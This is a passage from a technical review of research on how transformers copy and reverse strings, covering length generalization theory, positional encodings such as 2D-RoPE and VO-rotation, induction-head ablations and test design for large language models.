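The second inequality comes from counting pairs. There are fewer than L² pairs of places where two n-grams could start, and the n-grams in any pair are identical with probability 1/D^n. With 26 letters, strings of 300 and n = 5, the bound is 90,000 / 11,881,376, or just under 0.8 percent. Doubling the length multiplies the bound by four, while matching one more letter divides it by 26, so a modest window is enough for very long strings. Binary strings need a much longer window, and the network would have to match 24 symbols to bring the bound below 1 percent for a string of 300.

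As Guo and colleagues point out, this error rate covers only the L copied symbols. The guarantee does not extend to stopping.

#### Tests of a trained network

The 12-layer transformers in Jelassi and colleagues' length test, which trained on up to 50 letters and faced up to 1,000, differed in their treatment of position:

- NoPE uses no positional encoding. The network still receives some information about order, because each symbol can attend only to itself and to earlier ones.
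- ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two symbols.
- RoPE rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so that the score depends on the distance between them.
- Hard-ALiBi limits some heads to short windows, as in the construction.

On strings longer than those in training, NoPE and ALiBi did much better than RoPE. The network with Hard-ALiBi stayed almost perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters. A 1,000-letter string and its copy take up more than 2,000 tokens, while the training inputs had only 420. Copying strings twenty times as long as those in training this accurately looks like good evidence of a general procedure.

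A second test on the same network suggests otherwise. Jelassi and colleagues drew random strings and overwrote one n-gram in each with a copy of another from the same string. Accuracy hardly changed for duplicates of up to four letters but began to fall at five. Duplicates of any length would not have affected a network that copied by position. The network's accuracy at different string lengths also resembled that of an ideal copier that matches five letters. About 96 percent of random 1,000-letter strings contain no repeated 5-gram, but only about 35 percent contain no repeated 4-gram. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against a window of four, though it can hardly distinguish five from six.

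The training data may explain why the network matched about five letters. Among random strings of 50 letters, the longest it trained on, about 6 percent contain a repeated 3-gram, 0.2 percent a repeated 4-gram and fewer than one in 10,000 a repeated 5-gram. Matching three letters would therefore have caused regular mistakes in training, and matching five would have avoided almost all of them. The design may also have contributed, because the version that worked best had six heads with limited windows, the number needed to match five symbols in the construction. However, the trained network had ten more layers than the construction and could have combined heads to look further back.

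The duplicate test is evidence about this network only. Its long-range heads receive no positional information, so it has few ways to copy other than by matching. Networks with other positional encodings might copy differently and would need the same test.

### Unique and repeated symbols

Zhou and colleagues found that repetition also matters for transformers that learn a separate vector for each position. They trained some networks on strings in which every symbol was different and others on strings with only two distinct symbols. The longest training strings had 10, 20, 30 or 40 symbols, and the test strings had 50. The networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied the test strings perfectly. The networks trained on strings with only two distinct symbols failed completely on strings longer than their training strings.

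A perfect score on copying strings with no repeated symbols cannot show that a network has a general procedure. The network can copy these strings by looking up its last output symbol in the input and writing the symbol that comes next. This shortcut fails on aab, because the first a is followed by a and the second by b.

The failure on two-symbol strings is more surprising, because the networks could have copied most of them by matching longer sequences. In over 90 percent of random binary strings of 50 symbols, no sequence of 13 symbols appears twice. These networks had apparently learned neither to match that many symbols nor to copy by position at new lengths.

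#### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues explain the contrast by asking which procedures are simple for a transformer. They start from RASP, a programming language designed to describe what transformers compute. Each line of a RASP program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Programs cannot contain loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, but the whole program runs again for each symbol the transformer writes, which acts as an outer loop.

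RASP also allows operations that transformers rarely learn well, so the researchers defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Its variables are small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move from a position to the next or previous one, but it may not do other arithmetic with positions.

Copying unique symbols takes a very short RASP-L program, because the language's standard library includes an operation that returns the symbol after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying a string with repeats requires the network to look n places back. The obvious program computes n by subtracting one position from another, which RASP-L doesn't allow.

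The RASP-L conjecture states that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on familiar lengths is likely to generalize to longer ones if:

1. a single transformer can produce the right next symbol at every length;
2. the rule has a simple RASP-L program;
3. the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

The third condition connects the conjecture to the choice of training strings, because a shorter program that fits only the training data is a shortcut. For example, a program that copies by matching five letters makes almost no errors on random strings of up to 50 letters.

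The best evidence for the conjecture comes from an experiment on addition, which also requires the network to find symbols by position. With sums written normally, none of 20 networks at any training length up to 45 digits generalized. Zhou and colleagues then put a label in front of each digit, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1. The network could now find the digits it needed by matching labels, which was enough for it to generalize on sums of random numbers. For sums in which a carry passes through every digit, the researchers also had to reverse the answer so that the network wrote the last digit first. Most networks then added 50-digit numbers perfectly once training included numbers of more than 40 digits.

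The conjecture does not predict how far a network will generalize. Finding the shortest RASP-L program that fits a training set is probably infeasible, so nobody can calculate in advance how varied the data must be. Zhou and colleagues also make claims only about which tasks generalize, not about whether the trained network executes the program.

### What the C-RASP theorem proves

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalized much of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used C-RASP, a more precisely defined language whose main operation counts how many earlier positions satisfy a condition. Their version allows two kinds of positional information: whether one position is within a fixed distance of another, and regularly repeating patterns, such as odd and even positions.

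Veitsman and colleagues give a C-RASP program for finding the next symbol when no symbol repeats. At every place i, it evaluates these statements for all symbols a and b:

1. Previous(a): the symbol at place i − 1 is a.
2. Pair(a, b): somewhere up to place i, there is a b for which Previous(a) is true.
3. Next(a): the current symbol is s, and Pair(s, a) is true.

Suppose the network is copying 8 3 6 1 and has just written 8. Pair(8, 3) is true, so Next(3) is true and the output is 3. The first statement performs the function of a previous-token head, and the third performs the function of an induction head. A complete program also needs conditions for starting and stopping.

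The theorem concerns an idealized learner that is given the right output for every input up to length n/2. Among all transformers that have room for n symbols and reproduce those outputs, it chooses one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty on attention between distant positions. Huang and colleagues prove that if the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer gives the right output for every input up to length n, for every n above some threshold.

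Real training, by contrast, uses a sample of strings, adjusts weights step by step and may not find the simplest solution. The proof gives no value for the threshold and covers only transformers with learned position vectors or no positional encoding.

#### Why copying with repeats has no program

Huang and colleagues also prove that no C-RASP program of this kind can copy arbitrary strings. They imagine that Alice holds the first half of a sequence and Bob holds the second. If a task has such a program, Alice needs to send Bob only C log N bits for him to compute everything the transformer computes in his half. Here N is the length of Alice's half, and C is a constant that does not depend on N.

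In a copying task, Alice's half is the string and Bob's is the copy. A random binary string of a million symbols contains a million bits. Log₂ of a million is about 20, so C would have to be about 50,000. At a billion symbols, C would have to be about 33 million. The required value keeps growing with the length of the string, so no constant is large enough for every length.

This resembles the memory bound for fixed-state models but has a different cause. A transformer still has a vector for every input symbol, but with such limited positional information, attention can select symbols only by content, regular pattern or short distance. Attention combines distant symbols that look alike into a single total, which loses their order.

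The result shows that the complexity score has to keep rising as the strings get longer, so a learner that prefers simple solutions has no single solution to settle on. It does not prove that transformers must fail at longer copying. Huang and colleagues show that generalization fails if the test strings are sufficiently longer than the training strings, but they do not rule out generalization to double the training length.

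The link between C-RASP and actual training rests on experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. The models generalized when copying unique symbols but not when copying strings with repeats. Whether a task had a C-RASP program also predicted whether transformers would generalize on the other algorithmic tasks and on 17 sets of strings from an earlier benchmark. This is a strong record, but the theorem does not imply that transformers must fail on tasks without a program, so the evidence for those failures is only experimental.

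#### Why reversal comes out the same

C-RASP predicts no difference between copying and reversal. If no symbol repeats, changing Pair(s, a) to Pair(a, s) in the last line of the program above makes it reverse a string. If symbols repeat, reversal requires Bob to know as many bits as copying does, so Veitsman and colleagues could apply the same argument to it. The fixed sequence of distances in reversal (1, 3, 5 and so on) does not help, because those distances eventually exceed any limit a program sets.

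The prediction is about whether a network can be right at every length, so it can still hold if errors start at different points in long copies and long reversals.

Veitsman and colleagues tested the prediction by further training GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on each task with inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 101 to 200 symbols, the model copied and reversed strings of unique symbols perfectly but made errors on both tasks when symbols repeated. They counted only training runs in which the error on the training data fell to zero. Small transformers trained from scratch with RoPE also followed the predicted pattern, although the theorem does not cover RoPE.

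### How many layers copying by position needs

C-RASP rules out a single solution that works for all lengths, but it doesn't settle what a transformer can do up to a stated length limit. Wen and colleagues proved two results about this in 2026.

They showed that no one-layer transformer can copy all 62 binary strings of up to five symbols if its positional encoding depends only on distance, as RoPE and ALiBi do. The symbol to be copied is further back in a string of five than in a string of three, but a single layer has only the raw symbols and the distances between them to work with, and no earlier layer has computed the string's length.

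With two layers and RoPE, suitable weights do exist. The first layer can compute information about position, much like the labels described above, for the second to use. If the square root of the sum of the squared weights can be at most ρ, the network can copy every binary string up to a length proportional to ρ² / log ρ. This fits the C-RASP result, since longer strings require larger weights.

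Transformers with several layers can copy by position, so Wen and colleagues conclude that the networks' failures must come partly from which solutions training tends to produce. The 12-layer networks support this view, since they copied uniform binary strings perfectly but failed on uneven ones. Neither theorem covers stopping, because the examples end with the last copied symbol.

### Why some encodings lose count

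Guo and colleagues prove that some transformers cannot stop correctly on long runs of one letter. The proof applies to transformers that use NoPE or Hard-ALiBi with limited windows. It also applies to those that use ALiBi if the computer calculates each distance penalty by adding to the previous one and rounding.

A network without positional encoding can in principle count identical letters using its attention weight on the start marker. If it attends equally to the marker and to L letters, the marker's weight is 1/(L + 1). This is about 0.00332 for 300 letters and 0.00331 for 301, so the network has to detect a difference of roughly 0.00001 to tell them apart.

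Rounding can erase such differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, repeatedly adding 1 gets no further than 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Attention adds up one term per symbol, so with rounding after every addition, as the proof assumes, further copies of the letter eventually make no difference. The length of run at which this is certain to have happened is

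κ = Σ_ℓ (m_ℓ + 2^p)

where the sum runs over the layers, m_ℓ is the distance beyond which the positional adjustment in layer ℓ stays constant, and p is the number of bits per number. Making the network wider does not help, since the width does not appear in the formula.

The guaranteed threshold is very high. For six layers and 16-bit numbers, κ is at least 393,216. Saturation may set in much earlier, as it does in the bfloat16 example, but the theorem alone does not explain errors on runs of a few hundred or a few thousand letters. It also doesn't apply if the computer adds the terms exactly. Wen and colleagues propose an encoding that makes copying by position easier, 2D-RoPE, and Guo and colleagues propose another, VO-rotation.

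### Five encodings on the same training data

Guo and colleagues also compared five standard encodings in six-layer transformers. These were the four that Jelassi and colleagues tested and the sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to the vector at each position. All the networks trained on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters. One string in ten was random, one in ten was a single repeated letter, and the rest were blocks of identical letters, where the average block length varied. Each output had to finish with an end marker.

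The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent on strings of 1,993 letters, averaged over three training runs. The blocks in the middle column average 101 letters.

| Encoding | Random | Blocks of one letter | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

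These strings were within the training range of lengths, and the networks had trained on all three kinds, so unfamiliar lengths or patterns cannot explain the low scores. The ALiBi network did well on blocks, which suggests that its distance penalties gave it some information about its position within a run. Guo and colleagues computed those penalties directly, so their theorem does not apply to this network, but the network still usually failed on strings of a single letter.

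Hard-ALiBi shows the largest contrast. Its three networks correctly copied all 288 random test strings but only 5.6 percent of strings made of 1,993 identical letters. About 15 percent of random strings of the tested length contain a repeated 5-gram, so a network that matched only five letters would have failed on about 40 of the 288. If these networks copied by matching, they must have matched longer stretches than Jelassi and colleagues' network did, which makes sense because their training strings were up to forty times as long. But no practical window is long enough for a string of identical letters, because matching always retrieves the right letter and never indicates when to stop.

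## Finding the cause of a failure: inspecting, disabling and retraining the network

When a network copies or reverses a string wrongly, the fault may lie in its architecture or in its training. If the network is a language model, it may also have the skill but need a different prompt to use it. The wrong output can look the same in each case, but a different change should correct it:

| Cause | Change that should remove the failure | What stays the same |
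|---|---|---|
| The prompt did not call up the skill | Different wording or more worked examples | Weights and architecture |
| Training did not produce the skill | Longer training, or training on other strings | Architecture |
| The architecture rules the skill out or makes it hard to learn | A different design | Training data |

Retraining a network on new data can show that its architecture is capable of a task. If the failure remains, that is weaker evidence that the architecture is incapable, because other data or a longer run might have worked. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error hardly moved for about 40,000 updates and then dropped sharply. An experimenter who stopped at 30,000 might have wrongly concluded that the design didn't work.

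Inspecting the network helps the experimenter decide which change to try, because the method a network uses limits how it can fail.

### Reading attention maps

Graves and colleagues recorded where the Neural Turing Machine read and wrote. The equivalent for a transformer is an attention map, a grid that shows how much weight each token puts on every earlier token. The map contains a straight stripe if every token attends to the same marker, and a diagonal if each token attends to the one a fixed distance back.

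Wen and colleagues made such maps for a small transformer with RoPE, which had two attention heads in its first layer and one in its second. They trained it on imbalanced binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, then mapped its attention on a 100-symbol string that it failed to copy. The first layer showed both stripes and diagonals. The stripes were on the markers around the boundary between input and output, which a network could use to work out how far along it is. Wen and colleagues interpret the diagonals as a sign of matching, since an induction head depends on information collected from a fixed distance back. The head in the second layer attended to the correct source symbols but also, at regular intervals, to wrong symbols nearby. The maps looked similar when the network failed on a string longer than those in training.

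Wen and colleagues conclude that the network mixes copying by position with copying by matching. The attention maps fit this conclusion but are weak evidence on their own. In any single copy, the correct source is the same distance back at every step, so both methods produce a diagonal. The experimenter could distinguish the two methods by changing one symbol so that a repeated stretch occurs only once. If the stray attention came from matching, it should then disappear. Attention weights also show only where a head reads from, and the network may not use the information it reads.

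### How a network stores letters and places

Some networks compress the whole input into a single vector before they write anything, so the question is how that vector stores the order of the symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the idea that it is a sum with one term for each letter, and that each term combines a code for the letter with a code for its place:

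E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is the vector for the ith letter and r_i is the vector for its place. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch and shift the result. In the simplest case, A is 1, B is 2 and so on, and the vectors for the two places are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list BD then becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (2, 4), and DB becomes (4, 2). Adding the letter vectors alone would give 6 for both lists.

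McCoy and colleagues trained networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of 1 to 6 letters (interleaving means taking letters alternately from the start and the end). They trained ten networks for each combination of design and task, and all of them were almost perfect on new lists. They then fitted the formula to each network's internal vectors, replaced the real vectors with the ones the formula produced, and had the network produce its output from them. If the output was still right, the formula had captured everything the network needed for the task.

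They tried several ways of numbering the places. When each letter's place code gave its position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99 percent for 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 percent for the other. Counting only from the left generally worked better for the copying networks, and counting only from the right worked better for the reversing ones. This makes sense, because a reversing network always begins with the rightmost letter, however long the list is. A formula without place codes did badly on all three tasks but well on networks trained to sort lists alphabetically, for which the original order does not matter.

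McCoy and colleagues edited these codes to check that the networks relied on them. For example, they took a reversing network's vector for W X C, subtracted the term for C in third place and added the term for D in third place. The network should then write D X W instead of C X W. These edits worked almost every time in the three designs that store the list in one vector. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because it shows that changing one part of the code changes the corresponding part of the output.

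The study explains how these networks represent a list, but not how they build the representation or read it out. Numbering places from both ends includes numbering them from either end alone as a special case, so a good fit with it doesn't prove that a network records both numbers.

An orderly code doesn't imply a general procedure either. Numbering places from both ends takes 21 place codes for lists of up to six letters (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6). A seven-letter list would need seven more, which training would not have shaped. New combinations of familiar letters and places may also be a problem. When McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without lists that had C in third place, it could usually still predict the vectors for those lists, so the networks do combine letters and places systematically. But the networks themselves had been trained on such lists. McCoy and colleagues suggest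 that networks may develop orderly codes only for combinations in their training data, which would explain why earlier studies found such poor generalization to new ones.

### Disabling the heads that match symbols

In an ablation, the experimenter disables part of a network and measures how its accuracy changes. Veitsman and colleagues used this method to test whether transformers rely on induction heads to copy and on anti-induction heads to reverse.

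A previous-token head stores at each position the symbol that came just before it. Induction heads use this stored symbol to find the right position, while anti-induction heads output it. Veitsman and colleagues disabled induction by erasing the stored symbol from the information heads use to find a position, and disabled anti-induction by erasing it from the information heads retrieve. They did this in all heads at once, so "removing induction heads" means preventing every head from using the stored symbol to find a position. The heads can still do other work.

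They tested the models on random strings of letters in which no letter repeats, with these results:

| Disabled route | Copying | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fails | Almost unaffected |
| Anti-induction | Almost unaffected | Fails |

In models trained further on the task, disabling the relevant route reduced accuracy to zero, while disabling the other route had no effect. Models without this extra training showed the same pattern less sharply.

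A single ablation that lowers accuracy is hard to interpret, because almost any network stops working if enough of it is missing. In this experiment, each change ruined performance on one task but not the other, which rules out general damage. The results are strong evidence that the models need induction to copy these strings and anti-induction to reverse them.

The results don't show how the model handles strings with repeated symbols. Matching is enough when every letter is different, so a model might rely on it for those strings and use some information about position when letters repeat. The experiment also doesn't show that the two routes are sufficient, since the network must still start and stop correctly.

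Veitsman and colleagues use the same heads to explain why language models copy better than they reverse after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. They measured how strongly heads attended to the symbols each task requires and concluded that anti-induction is weaker and less common than induction in these models. They attribute this to text prediction, which they say requires induction more often. This is plausible, but they did not analyse the pretraining text to check.

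### Retraining on the task itself

If reversal suffers only because anti-induction is weak, more training should remove the gap. The experiment in which Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on 50,000 examples of each task also tests this. They shifted each example by a random number of positions so that untrained position vectors could not cause failures at the test lengths of 101 to 200 symbols. Training examples had at most 100 symbols, counting both the string and its output, so the longest training strings had about 50.

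After fine-tuning, the gap between copying and reversal largely disappeared. Fine-tuning for reversal strengthened the anti-induction heads, and fine-tuning for copying strengthened the induction heads. The architecture therefore cannot have caused the gap, which is what the C-RASP analysis had predicted.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning called up an existing skill or taught a new one. The paper describes the gap as a sign of "a latent ability that is difficult to elicit", but its conclusion says that fine-tuning works by "explicitly teaching the model its missing capacities". With 50,000 examples, either is possible. The ablations favour the first description, since reversal in the pretrained models already depended on anti-induction. Changing the prompt is a cleaner test because it leaves the weights unchanged, so a prompt that closed the gap would prove that the skill was already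 there. The gap persisted under every prompt Veitsman and colleagues tried, including prompts with only worked examples, so the wording of the instruction was not the cause. However, the failure of a few prompts does not prove that the skill was missing.

The errors on strings with repeated symbols, however, remained after fine-tuning. Similarly, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on 200,000 imbalanced binary strings, and it still miscopied binary strings. The models therefore probably needed more than a better prompt or a little practice. An architecture that makes a general solution hard to learn would explain these results, but two failed training recipes don't show that every recipe would fail.

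A smaller experiment by Veitsman and colleagues shows why this caution is needed. They trained small transformers with RoPE from scratch to copy or reverse strings without repeated symbols, and these networks did not generalize perfectly to longer strings. They then trained others to retrieve only the symbol after a given one, or only the symbol before it. Applied repeatedly, these networks copied and reversed longer strings perfectly. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, although training on the full task had not produced it.

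### Longer practice on a related task

Training a network on single retrievals while it learns to copy can also help it copy longer strings. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to copy strings of up to 16 characters. Networks that trained only on copying failed on longer strings. Others also practised associative recall, on inputs of up to 32 characters. In this task, the network receives a string followed by part of it again, and must output the character that comes next in the original string. If the string is 8 3 6 1 and the query is 3, the answer is 6. These networks could copy strings much longer than the 16 characters they had practised copying.

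The architecture alone cannot explain the original failure, because the architecture and the copying examples were the same. Training on longer inputs was not enough to fix it, since copying did not improve when Cai and colleagues replaced associative recall with reversal at the longer lengths. This fits Veitsman and colleagues' ablations, because associative recall uses the same matching step as copying, while reversal uses a different one.

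The networks that benefit may therefore have learned to copy by matching over longer distances. If so, they would have extended a shortcut rather than learned a general procedure, and they would still fail on strings with repeated n-grams. Testing them on such strings could settle this.

The benefit is also unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained five networks for each pair of tasks, using the same data but different starting weights, and some generalized much better than others. They examined this most closely for the addition task. Accuracy at lengths the network had seen only in the other task rose and fell during training, and accuracy beyond the longest length in either task remained low. In another addition experiment, the benefit was greatest when the maximum lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

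Cai and colleagues also looked for signs that the two tasks shared parts of the network. At several points in training, they disabled one attention head at a time and measured how much performance on each task dropped. In the string tasks, the benefit from the longer task tended to be greater when the two tasks depended on more similar sets of heads. Similarity between the tasks' attention maps did not track the benefit. The correlation with shared heads doesn't prove that sharing them causes the improvement, but it is a reason to trust ablations over attention maps when the two disagree.

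### Arranging text in rows: 2D-RoPE

An experimenter who suspects the architecture can change one part of it and train again. Wen and colleagues changed the positional encoding, because in copying the distance back to the source symbol depends on the length of the string. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row number and a column number, and each line break starts a new row. A prompt that asks for a copy of 8 3 6 1 then looks like this:

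| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | line break |
| Row 1 | Output | : | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | end marker |

After writing the 8 in row 1, the network needs the 3, which is one row up and one column to the right. The same step leads to the correct source for every other symbol, in strings of any length. After the last symbol, it leads to the line break, which can serve as the stop signal.

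Ordinary RoPE rotates a whole vector according to one position number. 2D-RoPE rotates half of the vector according to the row and the other half according to the column, so a single attention head can select a position using both its row and its column.

Wen and colleagues trained networks on imbalanced binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols. One-layer networks with 2D-RoPE perfectly copied strings about 1,000 times as long as those in training, and 12-layer networks did so for strings up to 100 times as long. Each of the eight networks was tested on only ten strings per length band, so the true error rate could still be a few percent. Even so, networks with standard encodings did far worse.

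The researchers also proved that a one-layer network with 2D-RoPE can copy every binary string up to length ρ^(d/12), where ρ limits the size of the weights and d is the number of dimensions that the encoding rotates. The theorem requires d to be at least 108, so the exponent is at least 9. For the two-layer network they constructed with ordinary RoPE, the length grows only as ρ² / log ρ. They proved in a second theorem that, under certain assumptions, an idealized learner that finds the best possible weights for all strings up to length L will also correctly copy strings up to length L^(√d/2). Like the theorems on ordinary RoPE, these cover whether the network copies the symbols correctly, but not whether it stops correctly.

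#### Results in language models

To test whether the advantage also holds in language models, Wen and colleagues took pairs of models that differed only in their positional encoding, pretrained them on web text, and then fine-tuned them on imbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent at four string lengths.

| Model | Encoding | Test strings | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
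|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 million weights | RoPE | Imbalanced | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million weights | 2D-RoPE | Imbalanced | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 730 million weights | RoPE | Recursive-flip | 15.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 730 million weights | 2D-RoPE | Recursive-flip | 92.8 | 76.7 | 45.7 | 10.9 |
| 1.4 billion weights | RoPE | Imbalanced | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion weights | 2D-RoPE | Imbalanced | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
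| 1.4 billion weights | RoPE | Recursive-flip | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion weights | 2D-RoPE | Recursive-flip | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The 1K column is the most useful for diagnosis because those lengths are familiar. Both larger models copied imbalanced strings almost perfectly. On recursive-flip strings, which have many long repeats and were not used in fine-tuning, the model with RoPE scored 21.6 percent and the one with 2D-RoPE scored 100 percent. This is good evidence that the encoding was a cause of the failures on repetition. Accuracy at 8K also depended heavily on model size, and more pretraining helped too. A 730-million-weight model with 2D-RoPE that trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion copied all the recursive-flip strings correctly, even at 8K.

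The new encoding did not noticeably harm other abilities. On a set of common-sense and knowledge tests, the larger model scored 46.8 percent with 2D-RoPE and 45.9 with RoPE.

A further experiment supports the explanation in terms of rows. When Wen and colleagues separated input from output with an asterisk instead of a line break, 2D-RoPE had no rows to use and lost most of its advantage on longer strings. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns during training how to assign rows and columns, still generalized.

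However, the design supplies much of the solution and fits only one layout of one task. If the text has several lines, each symbol has to be copied from as many rows up as the text has lines, so the required move again depends on the input. The grid doesn't simplify reversal either. To reverse 8 3 6 1 in the layout above, the network has to move 4 columns to the right for its first symbol, then 2, then 0, then 2 to the left. For a string of six symbols, the first move is 6 columns.

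### Counting with remainders: VO-rotation

Guo and colleagues designed an encoding for the hardest case, a long string of identical letters. Ordinary attention can count these letters only through tiny changes in its weights.

Their method, VO-rotation, rotates the vector that attention brings back. (V and O stand for values and outputs, the parts of attention that it changes.) Suppose a head attends to the marker at the start of the string and has a period of 5. The vector it brings back turns by a fifth of a circle for every place between the marker and the current token. The angle therefore gives the remainder when the distance is divided by 5, and a distance of 7 gives the same angle as a distance of 2. Several heads with different periods can together identify much longer distances. With periods of 2 and 3, for example, the pairs of remainders are:

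| Distance from the marker | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The pairs of remainders repeat every 6 positions, the product of the periods. In the string aaaa, the letters are at distances 1 to 4 and the end-of-input marker is at distance 5. The network measures its progress from a second marker, at the start of the output. After writing k letters, it attends to the input token whose remainders match those of k + 1. After four letters, it attends to the token with the pair (1, 2), which is the end-of-input marker, and stops. With six letters, the end-of-input marker would be at distance 7 and have the same pair as the first letter, so the network could not distinguish the two.

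In Guo and colleagues' construction, the second layer scores each input token j by

Σ_h [cos(2π(δ_j − δ_t − 1) / q_h) − 1]

where δ_j is the token's distance from the first marker, δ_t is the number of letters written so far, and q_h is the period of head h. The score is 0 if all the remainders match and negative otherwise. Guo and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer of this kind can copy every string up to any chosen limit N and stop correctly. The number of heads grows more slowly than the logarithm of N. Six heads with periods 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are enough to distinguish 30,030 distances.

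#### The collapse beyond 5,005

To test whether networks would learn this method in training, Guo and colleagues built two-layer networks with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 5,005. They trained three of these networks on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters, using the same mixture of random strings, blocks and identical letters as for the five standard encodings. The table gives average exact-match accuracy in percent.

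| String length | Random | Blocks of one letter | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,008 to 5,000 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 5,008 | 0.4 | 25.0 | 55.6 |
| 5,008 to 10,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.1 | 18.7 |

None of the standard encodings averaged more than 26 percent on identical letters near the training limit, even though those networks had six layers and were twice as wide. This comparison is less controlled than the one between RoPE and 2D-RoPE because the training schedules differed, but the difference in results is large enough that the encoding was probably responsible.

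The length at which accuracy collapsed shows what the networks had learned. Accuracy was still high at two and a half times the training length, but on random strings it fell almost to zero within eight more letters. A network that finds letters by their remainders must fail there, because the remainders start to repeat just beyond 5,005. Gradually accumulating errors would not cause such a sudden drop, and a shortcut tied to the training lengths would have failed near 2,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the networks have "likely learned" to use the remainders.

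As this explanation predicts, identical letters are the exception. Confusing one "a" with another doesn't change the output, so the network makes an error only if it confuses a letter with a marker. The three networks differed greatly in how often they did this, which explains the wide spread of their scores at 5,008.

Two further checks would strengthen the case. The first is to see where the original errors occur. In a string of 5,008 letters, the first three letters have the same remainders as the last three, the fourth matches the end of the input, and letter 5,005 matches the start marker, so the errors should occur at those few places. The second is to replace the period of 13 with 17 and retrain the network, which should move the collapse to just beyond 6,545.

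The result also shows that a network can pass a length test and still fail on longer strings. An experimenter who tested these networks only up to 4,000 letters would have found almost perfect accuracy at twice the training length, on both random and repetitive strings. The experimenter would have seen no sign of the limit at 5,005 and, without knowing the four periods, would have had no reason to test just beyond it.

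## Running the tests on large language models

An experimenter who trains a small network chooses its training strings and so knows the training range. Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial language model knows which strings the model copied or reversed in training, or how long they were. Its score on strings of 500 symbols measures how reliably it copies at that length, but not length generalization, because the training text may contain thousands of copies that long or none. This is a problem even for Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not say which lengths were familiar to the models because they did not analyse the pretraining text.

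A model could have memorized a long repetitive string, though not a long random one. There are only 26 strings of 300 identical lowercase letters, and a large collection of web pages could contain any of them. To measure length generalization, an experimenter has to fine-tune the model on a known range of lengths, as Veitsman and colleagues did with GPT-2. Even then, the pretraining data may have included longer copies.

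### Choosing the test conditions

Several other conditions affect the score, and the right setting depends on what the experimenter wants to measure.

| Condition | To isolate the copying or reversal procedure | To measure what a user would get |
|---|---|---|
| Training range | Fine-tune on a known range and test beyond it | Report accuracy at each length |
| Tokens | Choose or space the symbols so that each is one token | Leave the string as it is |
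| Prompt | Try several prompts on separate strings and keep the best | Use an ordinary request |
| Choice of each token | Always take the most probable one | Use the product's default |
| Output limit | Allow several times the length of the answer | Use the product's normal limit |
| Hidden reasoning | Turn it off | Leave it on and record how many tokens it takes |
| Code tools | Turn them off | Leave them on and record how often the model uses them |

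Tokens that contain several characters make reversal harder than copying. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so that 8361 becomes 836 and 1. A model can copy the number by writing the same two tokens. The reversal, 1638, becomes 163 and 8. Neither token occurs in the input, so the model must also have learned which digits each token contains. A model may therefore fail because it hasn't learned this, even if it has learned to reverse a sequence.

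Veitsman and colleagues prevented this by putting spaces between their letters and digits. In their binary tests, Wen and colleagues used 0 and 1 for Gemini and Qwen but 000 and 111 for GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek, so that each symbol was always one token. Guo and colleagues left their strings unspaced, which is closer to ordinary use. They note that one common tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 tokens of four b's each. If the length of a run is not a multiple of four, the model also has to produce the correct shorter token at the end.

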